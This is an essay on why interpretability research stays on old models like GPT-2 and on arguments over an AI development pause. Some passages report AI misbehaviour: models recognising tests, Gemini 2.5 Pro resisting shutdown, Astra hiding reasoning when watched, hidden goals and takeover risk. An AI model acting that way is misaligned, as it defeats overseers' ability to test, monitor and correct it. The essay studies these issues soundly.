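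An average lag can also rise even if researchers' habits stay the same. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) takes this into account. Suppose half of all papers always study GPT-2 and the other half study a model released that month. GPT-2 gets a year older every year, so the average age of the models studied rises by six months a year. Someone looking only at the average might wrongly conclude that researchers were losing interest in new models.

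### What keeps researchers on GPT-2

Researchers who develop a new circuit-finding method have to compare it with earlier ones. Chen and colleagues, who found that very different subnetworks can do the same task, report their main results on GPT-2 because it is the only model that all the earlier methods support. To use a newer model, they would first have had to adapt other people's code.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) made a similar choice in *IBCircuit*. Their method adds noise throughout the model and learns which components must stay free of noise to preserve its predictions. They tested it mainly on GPT-2, which they call a classical model for circuit research, and chose the indirect object identification (IOI) and greater-than tasks because others had already studied them. This was sensible for a fair comparison, but it also gives developers of later methods another reason to use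 GPT-2 and the same two tasks.

Shared software has a similar effect. TransformerLens, a free library originally written by Neel Nanda, lets researchers save, change or remove a model's activations while it runs. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, note that it speeds up testing and reduces the need for large computers. Anyone can download trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for GPT-2 small, and many tutorials use the model. A student can start an experiment on GPT-2 small within a day, but might need weeks to prepare a model without these resources.

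Repeating earlier work also keeps old models in use. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) re-examined what determines whether a model's output follows a fact it has learned or a false statement in the prompt. The original code was available but scattered, and many scripts needed major changes. The researchers reran the experiments in TransformerLens on the original two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, then added the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

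Some researchers choose GPT-2 small because it is weak. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which compares it to guinea pigs and white mice, studies languages with rules that no human language has. It argues that a stronger model might memorise these rules, which would hide any preference for natural languages. This is a good reason to use a small model, but the paper's further claim that results from GPT-2 small carry over easily to most language models is more doubtful. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 small alongside three newer models but warns that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms because it is so much less capable.

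The language study also cites researchers' control over training as a reason to use GPT-2. This reason applies to GPT-2's design rather than to the weights OpenAI froze in 2019, so counting papers that mention GPT-2 would overstate how much work goes into the original network.

Models released early may keep an advantage for years. *Constructing BERT Models* (2026) found that papers introducing the earliest members of the BERT family received about 50% more citations over three years than papers introducing the latest ones. The gap was small after one year and grew over the next two. This fits the idea that researchers settle on a few early models, though people often cite a model without using it.

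### The case for moving on

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the company's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks in near-complete detail. The team now chooses problems that it thinks matter for the safety of future AI and judges its progress by measurable tasks.

One reason to study newer models is that they do things older ones can't. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers then subtracted a direction in its activations associated with that recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. They could not have studied this recognition in GPT-2 small, and according to Google DeepMind, nobody had seen more than minor signs of it before 2025.

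The team was also disappointed by what reverse-engineering had achieved. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, whose reconstructions of a model's activations still contained large errors. It had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better than others on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team has not measured how much of a network is clearly structured, but its impression is that networks have some clear structure and a long tail of messier rules, and that nearly all the successes have come from the clear part. If so, returns from one network should fall steeply once researchers have explained its clear structure, much as in the sampling model.

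A further reason is that new topics have more easy discoveries left. The team thinks it is now much easier to have a large impact by studying reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, than by studying SAEs. This claim is about diminishing returns from topics and methods rather than from any particular network, and the team gives no figures for it.

The statement lists settings where researchers are likely to find something useful and explicitly leaves out tiny language models such as GPT-2 small. It argues that these models differ so much from the most advanced ones that a finding may be a quirk of the small model. The team would still support a project on a tiny model if it had an unusually convincing purpose.

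These reasons are mostly about relevance, and they depend on the team's goals. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it accepts that parts of its advice matter less to someone who only wants to understand networks. The team's move away from old models is therefore weak evidence that researchers have little left to learn from them.

### Objections to the statement

The longest discussion beneath the statement began with a commenter who thought that choosing projects by their expected impact would steer people away from major discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, least of all within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, more practical steps.

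The team had partly anticipated this objection. It agrees that curiosity may lead to the most important insights and that some researchers should follow it, but expects that too many already do because they enjoy it. However, the team says it is hard to tell whether reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. Even people at the centre of the field don't have the counts needed to settle the question.

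One commenter raised a different objection, that today's advanced models may also be poor guides to future ones. The commenter preferred models deliberately trained to have a property that researchers expect in future systems. Apparently a member of the team replied that such models can test a narrow prediction, but that exploring them freely is unlikely to reveal much that generalises. The objection somewhat weakens the team's case for excluding GPT-2 small, because every current model will eventually be old. But a recent model can at least show the behaviours people are worried about.

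One long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability wrote that it had dominated for years partly because people deferred too much to prominent researchers. Many readers disagreed. If the critic is even partly right, how much effort researchers earlier put into reverse-engineering was a poor measure of how much there was to find.

### Jobs, access and reviewers

A statement like this can change which models people study even if it doesn't persuade them. Google DeepMind researchers have supervised several projects in MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety research. A student who hopes to be supervised or hired by such a team has a practical reason to avoid GPT-2 small. No one seems to have measured how many students avoid the model for this reason, or how much funding has moved with them.

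Reviewers probably also encourage researchers to study large models, since a new method is more convincing if it works on one. Bian and colleagues, for example, tested whether their method could scale up. But there seems to be no published count of how often reviewers ask for such tests.

Limited access and resources make it harder for researchers to move to newer models. Outsiders can't examine the weights of most leading commercial models. Even the Google DeepMind team found it resource-intensive to look inside Gemini 2.5 Pro when investigating why the model sometimes resisted being shut down. The team read the model's written reasoning instead and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. Researchers who move to a newer model may therefore study its internals less.

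### Safe and risky choices in other sciences

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015) studied the same tension in biomedicine and chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*. They used millions of biomedical abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking those that appeared in the same abstract, and checked whether each paper introduced a new chemical or link or returned to known ones. Innovative papers were more likely to have a high impact, but the extra reward did not make up for the greater risk of publishing nothing, so most scientists had good career reasons to stay with familiar subjects.

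*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) examined why biologists keep studying the same small share of human genes. A small set of chemical, physical and biological properties predicted much of the variation in the number of papers per gene. Many of these properties affect how easy a gene is to study, especially with older techniques. Young researchers who worked on little-known genes were less likely to later lead their own laboratories. Choices made for convenience decades ago can therefore still determine what researchers study now, as with the yeast genes that dominate the literature.

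Neural networks probably shift this balance toward switching, because moving to a new network takes little work. A biologist who changes species may need new equipment and years of preparation. An interpretability researcher can often run a familiar method on a newly released model and get a new result with fairly little risk. Researchers will therefore probably keep their methods and favourite tasks for longer than they keep any one model, except where they need an old model for comparison.

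### What this means for the case histories

Research on InceptionV1 probably slowed after 2021 in large part because people left, since the few who returned to it soon found new things. But the limits of the tools had already slowed the original team, and those limits may have been one reason people left.

Papers about GPT-2 small keep appearing partly because it is a standard model for testing new methods, so the steady output probably overstates how much researchers are still learning about the model itself. Pythia's many checkpoints attract researchers who might otherwise prefer a newer model.

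Counting findings per researcher-year would remove part of the distortion, but the rate could still be misleading if the people who stayed were more skilled than those who left, or if failed projects went unrecorded.

Random assignment would deal with the first of these problems. A training programme could randomly assign 40 newcomers, half to GPT-2 small and half to one of the copies that other researchers trained from new seeds in 2021. These copies have the same design and size, but far fewer people have looked for circuits in them. Each newcomer would work for three months, for a total of ten researcher-years. They would all use the same tools to study behaviours drawn at random from ordinary text, and would report failures as well as successes. An explanation would count only if it predicted the network's answers on new inputs.

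The organisers would need to score the results in two ways. The first score would count every explanation that was new for the network being studied. If the easy findings in GPT-2 small are gone, the group with the less-studied copy should do better on this score. The second score would leave out any mechanism already known from another model. If the group's advantage disappeared on this score, it would have found mostly new examples of familiar mechanisms, and moving to the less-studied copy would have raised the number of findings without adding much to what researchers know about networks in general.

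## Arguments about a research pause spent on existing models

In 2023 thousands of people, including many AI researchers, signed an open letter asking companies to stop training more powerful AI for six months. Much of the debate that followed was about what researchers would do with the time. They can study existing models without a pause, but a pause gives them more time to do so before stronger models arrive.

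### Belrose's argument

Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at EleutherAI, argued that a pause would worsen research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Belrose argued that researchers need trial and error because hardly anyone gets a complex system right the first time. They have to see how it behaves, choose a correction and check whether the correction works. If governments banned anything stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, researchers could do this only with models that, in her view, developers could already align pretty well. Users could still trick GPT-4 into giving harmful answers, but Belrose counted this as a lack of robustness rather than misalignment, since even well-meaning people fall for manipulation. She also feared that without new models to test their theories on, researchers would settle on ones that sounded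 plausible but were false.

Belrose's historical example is alignment research before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they mostly worked on theory. She thinks this work achieved very little and may have misled people. Another participant in the debate, who had studied the game-playing system AlphaZero, valued one year of current progress above ten years of research from before 2018.

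Belrose later explained that she expected research during a pause to be of much lower quality, but not to return completely to pure theory. She also had objections that don't depend on how much researchers could learn from GPT-4. For example, she argued that hardware would keep improving during a pause, so AI might advance dangerously fast once the pause ended.

### Weak models and exhausted models

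Belrose mainly argues that GPT-4 was too weak, which is different from arguing that researchers had exhausted it. A model is too weak if it lacks the behaviour people want to study, and exhausted if researchers have learned nearly everything useful from it. GPT-2 small is too weak for many current questions, yet researchers can explain only a tiny part of what it does. More time or better tools can help researchers explain the behaviour a model has, but not study behaviour it lacks.

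The slow progress in alignment research before GPT-3 is evidence about doing research with weak models or none. Researchers had not spent those years studying one capable model until they ran out of findings. People who replied to Belrose also suggested that progress was slow because very few people worked on alignment and nobody knew what kind of system would lead to general AI. By 2023 there were more researchers, and most of them expected general AI to be built on deep learning, the technology behind GPT-4.

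Research on GPT-2 small also counts against the example, because the model was available before GPT-3 but researchers published most of their findings about it after GPT-3 came out. Belrose could fairly reply that stronger models had attracted the people and money for this research.

She wrote that it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, which was the closest she came to saying that research on it was exhausted. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, took her to mean that "the well is dry" until stronger models arrive, and replied that plenty of useful work could be done without them.

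Her claim was also about how GPT-4 behaves and didn't explain why. Scott Alexander's review of the debate, *Pause For Thought* on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Byrnes and others warned that training might produce a model that is agreeable to people with power over it while secretly having other goals. If so, GPT-4's good behaviour would be a reason to study it further.

### The case for pausing later

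People can agree with Belrose that researchers learn more from stronger models and still support a pause, if it comes late enough. Alexander describes a "surgical pause", which would begin just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to experiment on. Its length would depend on the lead over less careful competitors. If Western companies were two years ahead of China, they could pause for slightly less than two years.

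An anonymous researcher at a major AI company proposed making a pause conditional on test results. For example, a company might have to stop when its model could do, with 80% reliability, 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving on its own. The company could continue only after showing that it had dealt with the danger. The researcher also expected a later pause to last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would increase support for it.

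Frozen weights don't deteriorate, which strengthens the case for delaying a pause. Researchers who pause in 2026 can study the models of 2023 as well as newer ones, provided companies have kept the old weights and allow access. But this argument favours delay at every date, including the last one when a pause would still come in time. Alexander acknowledges that people may not know when dangerous AI is close, and says supporters of a surgical pause therefore recommend being very conservative about the timing.

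By late 2026, some people thought it was time for a pause, including Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he sees a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms for the most advanced AI until their security and alignment are ready. His reasons mainly concern the danger of continuing, and they would apply even if researchers learned rather slowly during the pause.

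### The catch-up case

Other people think researchers are so far behind that existing models could keep them busy for years. Alexander wrote in 2023 that the few alignment researchers he had asked "still have their hands full with GPT-4", though he wanted to see a broader survey. One person who replied to Belrose saw enough work for about six months, while another estimated five years, arguing that GPT-4 alone could support hundreds of doctoral theses.

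These were guesses, and writing many theses would not necessarily make the next model safer. One reply pointed out that interpretability researchers were still stuck on models the size of GPT-2 or smaller. This shows how far behind they were, but it may also mean that their tools didn't yet work well on larger models, in which case extra time alone would help less.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that even a small model might contain a billion or more features. Anthropic had found over 30 million in its medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which would be at most about 3% of the total. This percentage is very uncertain, because the number of features found depends partly on the size of the sparse autoencoder used to find them. Amodei also expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had traced only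 a few.

Dario Amodei suggested that if democracies had a one- or two-year lead over China, they could spend part of it on interpretability before building the most powerful AI. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose a model's problems between 2030 and 2035, but thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By these forecasts, even if a pause delayed that AI from 2027 to 2029, interpretability would be closer but probably still not ready.

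In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. Like Belrose, he thought the models of that time were too weak. They could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models were strong enough and called them "an almost endless gold mine". An extra year or two of alignment work, he thought, could greatly reduce the risk.

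The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists Amodei's uses for the time gained by slowing down, which include alignment, interpretability, more testing and better-run operations. He doesn't want research confined to existing models. Under his plan, companies would keep training new models more slowly and would learn partly from those. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic also sells new models, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer slowing down to stopping.

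In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align AI far more capable than people. Lifland and Amodei both want more time, but they disagree about how much a year of research would achieve.

### The pauses of 2026

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The company used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. Anthropic also paused some work for weeks that year to add safeguards.

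These pauses provide almost no evidence about what a year of studying existing models would yield. They were too short, since Cammarata and colleagues needed months to study ten curve detectors in InceptionV1. They were also meant to improve security, so they could have succeeded without anyone understanding the models better.

A longer test is unlikely to happen unless someone plans it. According to 80,000 Hours, no company wants to slow down first, because its rivals could release better models and win over its customers, investors and researchers.

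### How much is left, and whether it transfers

Without a real test, the best evidence comes from systems that researchers have studied for years. The worm is probably the most relevant case for judging how much is left to find, because biologists still can't explain most of its interneuron classes. Modern language models are far larger, so researchers are very unlikely to run out of things to find in them within a year or two.

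This supports the catch-up argument against anyone who thinks there is nothing left to learn from existing models. It is a weaker reply to Belrose, who could accept that GPT-4 contains enough unexplained detail for decades of study and still doubt that understanding it would help align a stronger system.

She doubts that findings from existing models will transfer to later ones. The most relevant result is that Pythia models of different sizes identify an indirect object by much the same steps, so an explanation found in one model can hold in others. But that task is simple enough for small models, and researchers have much less evidence about behaviours that appear only in advanced ones.

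According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that Astra could recognise a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading. Both behaviours make it harder to check whether a model is safe, and researchers could not have studied either in GPT-2 small. The catch-up argument for a pause is therefore stronger in 2026 than it was in 2023, as Amodei says. It could be stronger still in 2028, but by then it might be too late to pause safely.

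### Time, tools and AI researchers

Extra time helps less if researchers are waiting for a new tool. Amodei recalls that superposition held up work on language models until researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. The best evidence is the restart of work on InceptionV1, which required a new tool rather than a stronger vision network. The preceding three years had added little by themselves.

If useful tools appeared at random about once every three years, one extra year would have a 28% chance of producing at least one, and two years would have a 49% chance. The rate is a guess based on a single gap, and far more people now work on interpretability. Still, if tools are the main limit, a pause of a year or two could easily end before the next tool arrives.

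It is also unclear whether inventing tools requires new models. The idea behind sparse autoencoders was old, so in principle someone could have tried them on InceptionV1 years earlier. But researchers adapted them for language models, which were attracting interest because they kept improving. Both sides can therefore cite this example.

AI systems that do research could make each year of a pause more productive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on a benchmark for reproducing research results, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top fifteen months later. If thousands of AI agents could study existing models in parallel, they might do five years of human work in much less time.

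The main evidence against expecting so much comes from Bai and colleagues, who found reproducibility problems in nearly all the interpretability studies they reran. People did some of those studies, so the result doesn't show that agents are less careful. It suggests that checking results is already a bottleneck, which agents would make worse by producing studies faster than anyone can check them. Lifland is also sceptical and calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous".

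A pause on new models would also keep the AI agents doing the research at their current level of ability. This is one more reason to pause later, when the agents would be better at research. But they would then also be better at building their successors, which would leave less time to decide when to stop.
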